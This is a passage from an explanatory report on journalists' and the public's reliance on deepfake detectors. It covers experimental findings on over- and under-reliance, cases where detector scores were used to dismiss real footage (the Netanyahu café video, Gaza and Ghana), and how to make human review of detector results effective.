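A first impression is weak evidence, and people often can't tell when theirs is wrong. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, Chen and Goh (2026) asked 195 people aged 21 to 40 to judge real and deepfake videos and rate their confidence. Participants were less accurate on the deepfakes than on the real videos, and their confidence was a worse guide to whether they were right.

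An earlier example shows how little a match may add. In an inbox where 10% of pictures are fake, one detector's flag alone meant a 47% chance that a picture was fake. Suppose that the reporter also thinks it looks fake, and that the reporter's mistakes are independent of the detector's. The calculation multiplies the odds by the reporter's chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

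| How often first impressions are right | Flag, and it looked fake | Flag, but it looked authentic |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 48% | 46% |
| 66% | 63% | 31% |

If a reporter tells real pictures from fake ones with 51% accuracy, their agreement with the detector adds almost no evidence, though it may feel like confirmation. Even at 66% accuracy, a picture that both flag as fake has more than a one-in-three chance of being authentic. Their agreement adds even less if the same feature caused both judgements, such as skin smoothed by a phone's software.

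The right-hand column shows the harm in trusting the detector too little. If a reporter whose impressions are right 66% of the time thinks a picture looks authentic, they should put the chance that it is fake at about 5% before running the detector. A flag raises that chance to 31%, which is far too low to call the picture fake but high enough that ignoring the flag would be a mistake.

### What happens when the tool contradicts the person?

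Most people keep their original answer when an AI contradicts them. Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets containing more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, judging news headlines, predicting rearrests and spotting deepfake videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. People switched to its answer in only 34% of the cases where it correctly contradicted them, and rejected its answer in 80% of the cases where it wrongly contradicted them.

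The next table converts these averages into approximate counts for 1,000 cases. It covers only the 340 cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first.

| | Switched to the AI's answer | Kept their own answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong (210) | 71 | 139 (under-reliance) |
| AI wrong, person right (130) | 26 (over-reliance) | 104 |

Under-reliance therefore caused about five times as many errors as over-reliance in these disagreements. But people and the AI also made the same mistake in about 100 of the other 660 cases, since the AI was wrong in 230 cases and the person had started with the right answer in only 130 of them. These shared mistakes matter most for journalists who over-rely on a result that fits what they already believe. The person was already wrong, and no disagreement prompted them to look again.

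Berger and colleagues separate two reasons why people use advice badly. They may be unable to tell good advice from bad, or they may be too willing or too reluctant to accept any advice. Let *H* be the share of correct contrary advice that people accept and *F* the share of wrong contrary advice that they accept. The standard formulas are:

ability to tell them apart: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

general reluctance: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

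Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0. With *H* = 34% and *F* = 20%, *d′* is about 0.43 and *c* about 0.63. The positive *c* means that people were reluctant to accept advice in general. The *d′* is low, since people like these, given one correct and one wrong piece of contrary advice, would favour the correct one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

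A warning to be sceptical of detectors is likely to change how readily journalists accept a result (*c*) more than how well they tell correct results from wrong ones (*d′*). It would reduce over-reliance, but if journalists can't recognise the wrong results, they will also reject more of the correct ones.

Reluctance to rely on the AI led to more mistakes in these experiments because the AI was usually more accurate than the people. The same reluctance might be sensible in a newsroom. Rettinger and colleagues tested an experienced investigator who caught more fakes than any of the AI classifiers, and such a person should often overrule them. The right amount of reliance also depends on the material. *Is this real?*, a comparison of people and detection algorithms, found that the algorithm did much better than people on pictures of faces, which people judged no better than chance. People did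 better on videos, where the algorithm tended to label authentic material as fake. Someone who learned to trust a detector on faces could easily trust it too much on videos.

*Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2022) reports two online studies with 15,016 participants. In one part, 9,492 people judged videos, saw a leading model's estimate and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 66% to 73%, according to *Diverse Misinformation*. People and the model made different kinds of mistakes, so each could correct the other. But when the model was wrong, seeing its prediction often made people less accurate.

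Whether these participants relied on the model too little overall depends on how accurate it was. *Diverse Misinformation* gives its accuracy as 65%, while Berger and colleagues give 78% for the same experiment's model on the 54 videos in their reanalysis. If the higher figure applies, a typical participant would have done better by accepting every prediction. The model and the deepfakes both come from a competition whose videos date from around 2020, so the percentages are out of date. Participants gained from correct predictions and lost from wrong ones, and that pattern is less likely to have changed because it doesn't depend on a particular generator.

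### Are journalists less easily misled than the public?

*The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 27 journalists and 406 crowdworkers, members of the public who do small paid tasks online. Each participant rated the truthfulness of eight written news items about the environment, crime or gender, then saw an AI rating and could answer again. The researchers simulated the AI ratings and deliberately made two of them wrong, presenting one true story as fake and one fake story as true.

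| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the AI rating |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated AI | 75% | – |
| Crowdworkers | 73% | 82% |
| Journalists | 88% | 89% |

The crowdworkers improved, but the journalists hardly did. With 27 journalists and eight items each, one percentage point is about two extra correct answers out of 216. The journalists were less inclined than the crowdworkers to follow the AI on the two items it got wrong, so their greater resistance helped, at least with a tool that was less accurate than they were.

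However, the test made over-reliance fairly easy to avoid. Schmitt and colleagues chose a clearly true and a clearly fake story for the AI's two mistakes so that participants would have a good chance of noticing them. Judging by the participants' 88%, journalists can check a written claim against background knowledge, but they may not have a strong enough opinion about a suspicious voice recording to reject a detector's wrong score.

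Participants saw one of three versions of the AI. One gave only a rating, another highlighted passages in the story, and the third added a short written explanation. The written explanations helped the crowdworkers most, bringing them close to the journalists' accuracy, but they also led crowdworkers to trust the AI when it was wrong. People wrote these explanations to show what an ideal future system might produce, so a real tool's explanations might help less.

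The journalists rated the AI as more useful when it gave explanations, and they reported more trust in it at the end of the experiment, but their accuracy didn't change. Newsroom staff may therefore say a detector's explanations are helpful even if the explanations make no difference to their decisions. The evidence is thin, because only eight to ten journalists saw each version.

### Does distrust of AI stop people from following it?

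In interviews, fact-checkers almost always say that a person, not a detector, must make the final judgement. An experiment with the public suggests that such distrust offers less protection than it seems to. In *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 390 people in the United States judged faces with the help of what they believed were two AI detectors. The researchers described one as wrongly flagging 3% of real images and the other 30%.

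Both detectors were fake, and the researchers had made exactly half of each one's labels wrong, so the labels were no more informative than a coin toss. Participants rated their trust in the two tools at 3.75 and 3.62 on average, slightly below the neutral score of 4, but they still followed the labels more often than not.

Zhou and colleagues report how often people agreed with each kind of label. The table uses those figures to show how often people called a face real, depending on the label beside it. Before the task, half the participants read examples of harm from deepfakes, such as fake kidnappings.

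| Stated false positive rate | Read about harm | Called real when labelled "real" | Called real when labelled "synthetic" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | No | 67% | 41% | 26 points |
| 30% | No | 74% | 47% | 27 points |
| 3% | Yes | 70% | 43% | 27 points |
| 30% | Yes | 72% | 37% | 35 points |

Real and generated faces were equally common under both labels, so the labels were uninformative, and people who ignored them would have answered almost the same way under each. But the labels shifted answers by at least 26 points, even though participants said they distrusted the tool.

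People also agreed with "real" labels more often than with "synthetic" ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people who learn only about a tool's false alarms may assume that it rarely misses a fake. This would be a serious mistake with actual detectors, many of which missed more than half of the fakes in tests on news pictures. Another possible explanation is that people tend to take deepfake faces for real ones even without a tool, as *Is this real?* found. Zhou and colleagues had no group that judged the faces without labels, so their experiment can't separate this tendency from trust in the "real" label.

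The effect of reading about harm is also uncertain. People who had read examples of harm were more likely to follow a "synthetic" label from the tool with more false alarms, perhaps because they preferred to be cautious. But they reported no more concern about deepfakes than people who had not read them, so the examples may not have worked as intended.

Journalists' scepticism seems more genuine than that of Zhou's participants. In the role-play, they contacted sources before using the detector, and in the experiment by Schmitt and colleagues, they resisted wrong ratings better than the public did. The interviews could still miss over-reliance, because journalists wouldn't have felt they were relying on the tool when they accepted a result that looked right.

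### Does it matter who gives the advice?

People give the same kind of advice different weight depending on its source. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, asked students to estimate how much of a news article a human had written. The students then saw an estimate from ChatGPT (using GPT-4), from another student or from a linguistic expert, and could revise their own. The researchers measured reliance as the fraction of the distance that a student moved towards the advice:

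weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A student who first answers 40%, sees advice of 80% and settles on 60% has given the advice a weight of 0.5, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely).

In Fu and Hanaki's experiment, students relied more on both ChatGPT and experts than on other students. Their greater reliance on ChatGPT was reasonable because its advice was better than other students'. Their preference between ChatGPT and experts changed between rounds, and in the 2025 round they relied more on experts, according to the August 2026 version of the paper. Fu and Hanaki suggest that beliefs about AI detection had changed over time. If so, measurements of trust in AI can become outdated even when the tool stays the same.

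A large gap between the advice and a student's first estimate made the student more likely to change the estimate, but reduced the share of the gap they closed. Moving partway makes sense for an estimate on a scale, but a reporter with a surprising detector score often has no middle position, because the picture either goes into the story or stays out. The closest equivalent is to delay publication and keep checking, as Morgan did at first.

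Accuracy improved mainly when the advice was good and the students used it. But the task was very different from newsroom work. The articles were in Japanese, and GPT-2, a very old language model, had written the artificial passages.

### How closely do these experiments resemble newsroom work?

None of the experiments combined working journalists, a current detector and real consequences.

| Study | Participants | What they judged | Tool |
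|---|---|---|---|
| "Dungeons & Deepfakes" | 24 US journalists, and later journalists in Bangladesh | Videos in invented news scenarios | DeFake |
| Schmitt and colleagues | 27 journalists and 406 crowdworkers | Written news items | Simulated, right on six of eight |
| Groh and colleagues | 15,016 members of the public | Videos from around 2020 | A leading model of that time |
| Zhou and colleagues | 390 members of the public | Pictures of faces | Simulated, right half of the time |
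| Fu and Hanaki | Students | Articles partly written by GPT-2 | ChatGPT with GPT-4 |

The role-play is the most realistic, because its participants could call sources, run a detector or refuse to publish. But none of them risked losing a job or being sued over a wrong decision. Real consequences might make journalists more careful, as the extra checking of high-impact videos suggests. Journalists might also be more tempted to rely on a detector, because they could cite its result to defend a decision that turned out badly.

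DeFake was also a tool for a limited group of journalists, and its developers advised caution about releasing detectors before journalists understood what the tools could not do. Reporters can now try several free detectors in a few minutes. A study of one tool can't show what reporters do when they dislike the first result and can easily try another detector.

The share of fakes in an experiment may matter more than any of this. Half of the videos that Berger and colleagues took from Groh's team were deepfakes, as were half of the faces in Zhou's experiment. When fakes are that common, most of a reasonable detector's flags are correct, so a researcher would conclude that someone who accepts every flag is relying on the detector mostly appropriately. In an inbox where fakes are rare, accepting every flag would often be over-reliance, because more of the flags would be wrong.

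## What happens when a detector's result is used to dismiss real footage?

A newsroom that gets a false positive can find the mistake by checking other evidence before it publishes. If somebody posts the same result online, people who want to dismiss the footage can share it as proof, and a correction may never reach them. Others dismiss real footage by claiming that AI made it, without running any tool.

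### How did a score of 96.9% become "proof" that Netanyahu was dead?

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, a rumour spread that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had died. The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March, according to *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026). In one frame of a press conference on 12 March, part of his palm looked like a sixth finger, and doubters concluded that AI had generated the footage.

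On 15 March, Netanyahu posted a video from the Sataf café, near Jerusalem, in which he joked about the rumour and held up his hands. Hive's detector rated the video 96.9% likely to be AI-generated. Blachez and colleagues report that users posted this result beside the clip, and that some claimed it proved he had been killed. Chopra (2026) reports in *What's real anymore?* that other tools reached the opposite conclusion, but people who saw only a screenshot of Hive's result could not have known that from it.

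The next day Tasnim, a news agency run by Iran's Revolutionary Guards, published an article calling the video fake. *Netanyahu denies death rumours in social media clip* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes how the article included a screenshot of an X post with a detector's result. X's chatbot, Grok, gave contradictory replies, some of which called the video a deepfake and cited the unchanging level of the coffee. A reader could now find apparent agreement among a detector, a news agency and a chatbot, but all three had assessed the same clip and none added evidence from the café.

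Even a correct flag would not have shown that Netanyahu was dead, because a living politician can also post an AI-generated video.

The best evidence that the video was real came from other sources. The café posted its own pictures of the visit. Tuquero found that the room's beams and shelves matched those in a video that a design studio had posted in September 2025. Two researchers at Northwestern University found that a screen on the counter showed a date in 2026, not 2024 as some users had claimed.

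The same researchers got mixed results when they analysed Netanyahu's videos for signs of AI. GetReal Security, a detection company, found none in the café video. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM sent the café video to WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, where three teams judged it very likely authentic (Chowdhury, 2026, *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*). Some of the teams' tools flagged the pixels around the coffee cup, but the experts attributed this to the contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket.

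The blurred background probably caused Hive's error. Blachez and colleagues suspect a filter or a light edit, while the Force's experts suggest a phone's portrait mode, which blurs whatever is behind the subject. Neither explanation is certain, because Hive didn't answer NewsGuard's questions and neither account describes a test of the same footage without the blur.

Tal Hagin, an analyst who investigates AI-generated media, told BOOM that showing that an official government account has posted a fake takes much stronger evidence than showing that a random TikTok video is fake. The base-rate formula supports this. Suppose that one in 100 videos on such an account is AI-generated, and that a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the authentic ones. A flagged video would then have only a 15% chance of being AI-generated, even before considering the café's photographs.

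Netanyahu posted another video on 16 March. Users noticed that a ring seemed to vanish from his finger, probably because of compression or dropped frames, and a Community Note on X cited the ring and called the footage fake. Hagin observed that when one of these clues turned out to be wrong, people moved on to the next without reconsidering their conclusion.

### How did a free detector mislead people in 2023?

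A similar case occurred in October 2023, after Hamas's attack on Israel, when official Israeli accounts posted a photograph of what they said was a baby's burnt body. Israel and President Biden had already claimed that Hamas had beheaded 40 babies. No public evidence supported those claims, and the White House retracted its statement, according to 404 Media's *AI Images Detectors Are Being Used to Discredit the Real Horrors*. People therefore had some reason to doubt what they were told about the photograph.

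The influencer Jackson Hinkle posted a screenshot in which the detector AI or Not labelled the photograph as AI-generated. The post had more than 21 million views before it came down, according to The New York Times' *A.I. Muddies Israel-Hamas War in Unexpected Way* (2023). The company later changed its finding to "inconclusive", saying the image was compressed and someone had altered it to hide identifying details.

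When Deutsche Welle's fact-checkers (2023) ran the photograph through AI or Not, the tool did not classify it as AI-generated. Hive rated the photograph genuine, and Hany Farid, a forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, found no sign of AI. AI or Not said that it had refined its detector, which may explain why the new result differed from the one still shown in the screenshot.

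These checks made it very unlikely that AI had generated the photograph, but they could not establish who the child was or how the child had died.

### Why do false technical claims look convincing?

Readers often see fact-checkers cite detector scores, so a screenshot of one looks like normal evidence. For example, VERA Files cited a Hive result of 99.8% in the verdict of *Clip of 'news report,' protest on Iran's surrender to Israel FAKE* (2025), along with the absence of credible news reports. Someone who posts only a percentage appears to be using the same method.

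Some people go further and produce technical-looking images of their own. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) describes photographs that Erfan Kouchari took after a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran on 1 March. An X user posted coloured "heatmaps" of them and wrote that the photographs were very likely all AI-generated. Two specialists said the heatmaps did not look like real forensic ones, and one believed AI had made them.

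A week later, an account calling itself a research institute attacked a New York Times photograph of a crowd in Tehran. It used error level analysis, a real technique for finding uneven compression, but applied it to a screenshot of an Instagram post, with the app's buttons still visible. Taking a screenshot adds its own compression marks, so the result was not evidence about the original photograph. The account's thread still got more than 600,000 views. A newsroom facing such a claim should ask which file the person tested and with what tool, then repeat the test on the original.

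### Does calling real footage fake work?

During Ghana's 2024 election campaign, a video circulated showing Matthew Opoku Prempeh, the governing party's vice-presidential candidate, promising small-scale miners that the government would return their seized excavators. The promise was damaging because illegal mining has destroyed forests and polluted water in Ghana. According to MyJoyOnline, the campaign's spokesperson called the video "doctored" and said the full 20-minute recording did not contain the quote, but the campaign cited no detector.

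A short statement from the campaign made it necessary for Ghanaian journalists to check the footage. They found versions filmed from different angles, all with the same words, according to Agunwa and Cobbinah (2025). The broadcaster GHOne asked two sign language interpreters what the interpreter on stage had signed, but they disagreed. The journalists then turned to the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, where four expert teams found no evidence of AI manipulation. Two of those teams also ran detectors, which flagged nothing.

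Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for what people gain by dismissing real evidence as fake. Agunwa and Cobbinah report that a third of the cases that reached the Force in 2024 involved politicians trying this. The Force takes unusually difficult cases, so the tactic's share of all disputed footage may be much smaller.

In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) tested whether dismissing a real video as a deepfake works. In early 2024, they showed 182 people in Germany a real video of one of two US politicians slurring their words, and asked them to imagine seeing it with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read one of two statements the researchers had written for the politician. Half read a denial calling the video a deepfake, and half read an apology.

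| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | After a deepfake claim | After an apology |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership ability, politician A | 4.39 | 2.97 |
| Leadership ability, politician B | 4.07 | 3.01 |
| Video seems manipulated, politician A | 5.21 | 4.09 |
| Video seems manipulated, politician B | 4.12 | 3.32 |

Lying worked clearly better than apologising, but the experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent. Some of the gap may therefore exist because apologising hurt the politician by acknowledging the incident. The researchers' analysis fits this explanation, since a stronger belief that the video was manipulated accounted for only about a sixth of the effect on leadership ratings (0.20 of 1.22 points).

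Earlier experiments that Grohmann and colleagues summarise did compare lying about a scandal with staying silent. Politicians who dismissed a written report of the scandal as misinformation gained support. When people had seen a video of the scandal, a general warning about misinformation didn't help the politician, though there were some signs that blaming opponents did. Participants found about half of those videos somewhat familiar, which may have made them harder to dismiss. Deepfakes have also become better known and more realistic since then, so the results may underestimate how well the tactic works now.

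In both sets of experiments, participants had only the politician's word that the evidence was fake. A screenshot of a detector's result might make the lie more convincing, and footage from a second angle might expose it.

### Why is authenticity harder to show than fakery?

A verifier can often show that a picture is fake with one good piece of evidence, such as the unedited original. To show that a video is authentic, the verifier has to show that every plausible kind of deception is unlikely, including AI generation, misleading cuts, an impersonator and a staged scene. A detector that finds no sign of AI provides evidence against only some of these. Wojciak and anlen say that showing footage is authentic takes deeper technical analysis and knowledge of the local context.

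Doubters can also claim that the footage came from a generator too advanced for experts to recognise. The experts in the Ghanaian case were open to this objection because they relied partly on the argument that AI could not yet generate a whole body from several angles with matching speech and hand movements. That argument gets weaker as generators improve, and evidence from outside the file holds up better.

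**Other camera angles.** If several people at a rally filmed the same sentence, a forger would have to change every recording in the same way and post them all from separate accounts. Comparing the recordings also helps rule out ordinary editing, which mattered in Ghana because the campaign had called the footage "doctored". Copies cropped from one recording count as a single recording. In Niloofar Square, a second photographer, Hamid Vakili, took pictures from another position seconds after Kouchari. Both worked for the same picture service, so a sceptic could still suspect collusion, but faking two consistent sets of pictures would be much harder than faking one.

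An unedited original or a longer recording can help show that disputed footage is real. Kouchari posted edited and unedited versions of the disputed pictures, with the same people in identical positions. The unedited one was flat and naturally lit, so heavy processing could explain why the published version looked artificial. In 2025 Alexander Afenyo-Markin, the minority leader in Ghana's parliament, said that a clip of a confrontation with a police officer was AI-generated. Fact-checkers disproved this by comparing the clip with an extended recording of the protest, according to GhanaFact's *Claims that Afenyo-Markin's police 'assault' video is AI-generated are False!* (2025).

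The beams and shelves in the footage matched the real café, but someone could have given an AI generator pictures of the room. The café's own photographs of the visit were therefore stronger evidence than the match.

Witnesses can confirm what happened, though some have reasons to lie. In another Ghanaian case, a politician said that a video of former president John Kufuor was probably AI-generated. GhanaFact's *Mac Manu makes false claim about viral Kufuor video being likely AI-generated* reports that a member of the team of the politician who visited Kufuor confirmed his comments, and that news reports showed the meeting. A detector's result also supported the video's authenticity, but the evidence would have been strong without it.

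People may not accept that an image is real even when the evidence is good. Kouchari wrote that even the raw photographs would not persuade the accusers, and deleted the post after it received 615 likes. Sam Gregory of WITNESS told BOOM that some human rights groups now ask the Force to examine genuine footage before they publish it, because they expect somebody to call it AI-generated.

### What does each kind of error cost?

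The table shows what can happen if someone acts on a detector's mistake.

| | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| Newsroom | It drops a true story or accuses an honest source | It publishes a fake and loses readers' trust |
| People filmed | Others deny what happened to them | Others believe they did something they did not do |
| Court | It excludes sound evidence or punishes an honest party | It decides a case on invented evidence |

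False accusations can take up a newsroom's time even when it has made no mistake. Social media users accused Spain's public broadcaster, RTVE, and other outlets of using a fake picture to illustrate destruction in the Iran war. The picture was real, but Grok kept labelling it as old for hours, according to EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines*. RTVE's verification staff had to defend the picture when they could have been checking new ones.

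When a detector wrongly flags real footage as AI-generated, the people filmed can lose part of the record of a death or injury. Failing to detect a fake can also harm real victims. After a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab killed children, an official Iranian account posted a picture of a child's bloodied backpack that AFP found was very likely AI-generated. If a newsroom had published the picture as evidence, anyone who wanted to deny the deaths could have pointed to the fake.

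In a Georgian case against protesters, a detector flagged a video used as evidence because it contained blurred sections and a red circle. Wojciak and anlen report that the Force's experts recognised these as ordinary edits, added to draw attention to details relevant to the case. A court that relied on the flag alone might have discarded genuine footage.

Edits matter in court even when no AI is involved, because splicing can change the apparent order of events. In August 2025, a forensic bureau reported that video evidence against two Georgian activists had been spliced together from different footage, according to Civil.ge's *Liveblog* (2025). It is unclear whether this was the same video.

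A judge in California's Alameda County dismissed a civil lawsuit in September 2025 after concluding that a video of a witness testifying was a deepfake, and called for sanctions on the people who had brought the case (University of Colorado Boulder, 2025). The defendants could have lost because of invented testimony if the judge had missed the fake, but the judge would have punished honest people if the testimony had been real.

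US defendants have also tried to use the possibility of deepfakes to challenge evidence. A lawyer for Guy Reffitt, who was on trial over the attack on the US Capitol, argued that prosecutors could not prove that a picture of Reffitt was unaltered, according to Gizmodo's *January 6 Rioter Tried to Use Deepfake Argument To Toss Aside Evidence*. Another defendant, Doolin, objected to YouTube videos because nobody had documented who had handled them, LexisNexis reports. Doolin's objection is more useful because it identifies a specific gap in the evidence that prosecutors could try to fill, whereas almost any recording could in theory have been faked.

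The public seems to worry less about false positives. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), 33.6% of respondents said leaving an AI-generated image unlabelled was worse than labelling a real image as AI, 17.4% said the opposite, and almost half thought the two mistakes equally bad. But the question was about labels on social media posts, and people might answer differently about a photograph of a war crime.

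A newsroom can weigh the two errors by estimating the harm from each. Let *A* be the harm from treating authentic footage as fake, and *B* the harm from treating a fake as authentic. If *P* is the chance that the footage is fake, treating it as fake has an expected harm of (1 − *P*)*A*, and treating it as authentic has an expected harm of *PB*. Treating it as fake is therefore the less harmful choice only when

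*P* > *A* / (*A* + *B*)

If publicly calling a real video fake would do three times as much harm as accepting a fake one, the newsroom should be more than 75% sure that a video is fake before saying so. Holding a video back for an hour usually does much less harm. If that harm is a ninth of the harm from publishing a fake, a 10% chance that the video is fake is enough to justify the delay. In the earlier example of an inbox where one picture in ten was fake, a picture the detector flagged had a 47% chance of being fake. By these estimates, that is high enough to hold the picture back and keep checking, but well below the 75% needed to call it fake publicly.

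## What makes human review of a detector's result effective?

Holding back a flagged picture for review prevents a mistake only if the reviewer can tell when the detector is wrong. Research on people and AI suggests that reviewers can do this mainly when they have evidence the tool didn't process and know how to interpret it. Giving them the final say doesn't provide that evidence or skill. Researchers have tested a few safeguards that might help, but hardly any of them in a newsroom.

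### Does a person in charge correct the machine?

Fact-checking organisations have written this assumption into their rules. Fengler (2026), in *Fact-Checking*, describes a study of 18 such organisations' AI guidelines that was presented at a conference in Dortmund. The guidelines stress human oversight, accountability and openness about the use of AI, and they often forbid staff to produce content automatically. These rules establish who is responsible for a verdict, but they don't show how often that person notices a detector's mistake.

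*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in other fields that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported differences as *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, where about 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

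The result depended heavily on which was better to begin with. Where people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse (*g* = −0.54). One team ran the same experiment with different material:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

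Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. A 2025 study of lie detection, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, fits this pattern. Its model rated a randomly chosen lie as more likely to be false than a randomly chosen true statement 90% of the time. People who saw the model's predictions did so 76% of the time, so their changes replaced more right answers than wrong ones.

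A verifier could be better or worse than the detector. The investigator who caught more fakes than the classifiers in the test by Rettinger and colleagues resembles the people who were good at identifying birds. A reporter listening to a short voice recording in an unfamiliar dialect is probably closer to the people judging hotel reviews. The same reporter may be much better than the detector an hour later, after reaching someone who was in the room.

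*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer analysis by the same team, used AI agents to search the literature and extract results from 420 papers on generative AI. The averages were similar. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this is only a correlation. In verification, that might mean letting software pull frames from a video and search for copies while a person phones the witnesses. The analysis left out simple classifiers, so the 2024 figures are probably the better guide to detectors.

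Laws, like newsrooms, often assume that human review will catch a tool's errors. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green argues that people mostly can't provide the protection these policies promise, and that the promise itself does harm by making faulty tools look safe and reducing the pressure on those who sell or adopt them. A newsroom may do the same harm when it answers complaints about a detector by saying that "a human always decides."

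### What evidence does the reviewer need?

An example shows how much effective review depends on separate evidence. Take the earlier inbox of 1,000 pictures, 100 of them fake, and a detector that catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of authentic pictures. It flags 170 pictures, 80 fake and 90 authentic. Suppose a reviewer then looks for earlier copies, witnesses and other footage, and this evidence clears 80% of the flagged authentic pictures but mistakenly clears 10% of the flagged fakes.

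| What the reviewer does with the 170 flags | Authentic pictures treated as fake | Fakes treated as authentic |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts all of them | 90 | 20 |
| Checks each one against separate evidence | 18 | 28 |

Checking the detector's results cuts the total number of errors from 110 to 46, although it lets eight more fakes through. A reviewer who only looks at the score and agrees with it corrects none of the 110 errors, however senior they are.

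The other 20 fakes never reach the reviewer in either case, because the detector didn't flag them. If the reviewer checked all 830 unflagged pictures in the same way, they would find 18 of these fakes but also wrongly doubt 162 authentic pictures. A newsroom could instead check a random sample of unflagged pictures to estimate how many fakes the detector misses, and separately check any picture that would do serious harm if it were fake.

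Sometimes a reviewer has no evidence apart from the detector's result. Some experts at WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, for example, chose not to watch extremely graphic footage, so they reviewed only the tools' scores.

Their choice was reasonable, since watching people suffer can do lasting harm. Wojciak and anlen advise organisations to plan for cases in which human review is unsafe or unethical. Such a plan could still give people work that doesn't involve viewing injuries, such as tracing the first upload, matching a street in a cropped still, or talking to the person who filmed the footage. If nobody can do any of this, the report should state that the finding comes from tools alone.

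### When do expertise and time help?

Experts help when they know about the specific point in dispute. The Force's experts were skilled in audio forensics, but that was not enough when they didn't know the language of a recording. In an Indonesian case, a poor-quality recording appeared to capture a minister berating staff. Wojciak and anlen say the experts could confirm the tool's result because they knew what AI audio can do.

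In a study outside newsrooms, Berger and colleagues tested a procedure in which a second person settles any disagreement between the first person and the AI. If the second person was among the most accurate third of participants, the procedure beat ordinary AI advice by 5.6 to 17 percentage points, and the gain was largest when the first person was least accurate. If the second person was among the least accurate third, it did 1 to 3.3 points worse than ordinary AI advice. A newsroom would therefore gain little by sending disputed cases to whoever is free.

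Wrong algorithmic advice can also make experts' judgements worse, according to research that Green cites. A forensic specialist who reads the detector's score first may examine the file with that answer in mind.

Extra time helps a reviewer mainly by letting them collect new information; looking at the same file again is much less useful. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026), 110 people judged 40 videos, learned the right answer after each one, and later judged the same 40 again. They reversed 27.6% of their answers, but their accuracy rose by only 4.7 percentage points. Since there were only two possible answers, about 16% of all judgements must have changed from wrong to right and about 11% from right to wrong.

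The people who made those new mistakes had already seen the correct answer. A reporter who keeps replaying a clip doesn't have that help, and may talk themselves out of a sound judgement.

### Who can overrule the tool?

Reviewers need the authority to reject a result, but they may still use it badly. Green describes how London police, who did not have to follow a live face recognition system, judged its matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. Judges in several US jurisdictions, by contrast, often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

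Some evidence also favours discretion. An evaluation that Green cites found that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening tool's errors. The Force's experts likewise overruled the flag on the Georgian protest video. They could explain what had misled the tool, which is a better reason for an override than a feeling that the footage looks real.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility for harm without the means to prevent it. For example, a newsroom's system might automatically and wrongly label a reader's video as AI-generated. The night editor would be blamed for the false accusation even though only a product manager could remove the label.

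Editorial authority can also weaken without a deliberate decision. *FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026) divides this authority into the right to decide, recognition as a legitimate source of knowledge, and responsibility for the outcome. Based on a review of 209 works, it argues that newsroom staff gradually defer to language models through daily habits while remaining formally responsible. Some power also moves to the companies that supply the tools. For example, a vendor that changes a detector's threshold changes how many pictures staff must defend. The paper interprets earlier research, mostly about language models, so it identifies a risk for detectors but doesn't measure it.

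A Polish fact-checker described an organisation where everyone on the team has to agree before an article is published, so any member can stop a mistake. This should prevent some hasty verdicts, but it works less well if the whole team has seen the same detector score and nobody has looked for other evidence.

### How do reviewers learn whether they were right?

Without later feedback, a reviewer can't know whether their overrides help. Hashmi and colleagues found modest evidence that feedback improves judgement. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0% on one set of videos and from 59.5% to 68.2% on another. They missed fewer fakes but wrongly doubted just as many real videos as before, and they remained overconfident by about 12 percentage points.

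Even these gains may not carry over to new material. Participants judged the same videos twice, so some may have remembered answers instead of learning what to look for. The study had no group that saw the videos twice without feedback, and nobody used a detector.

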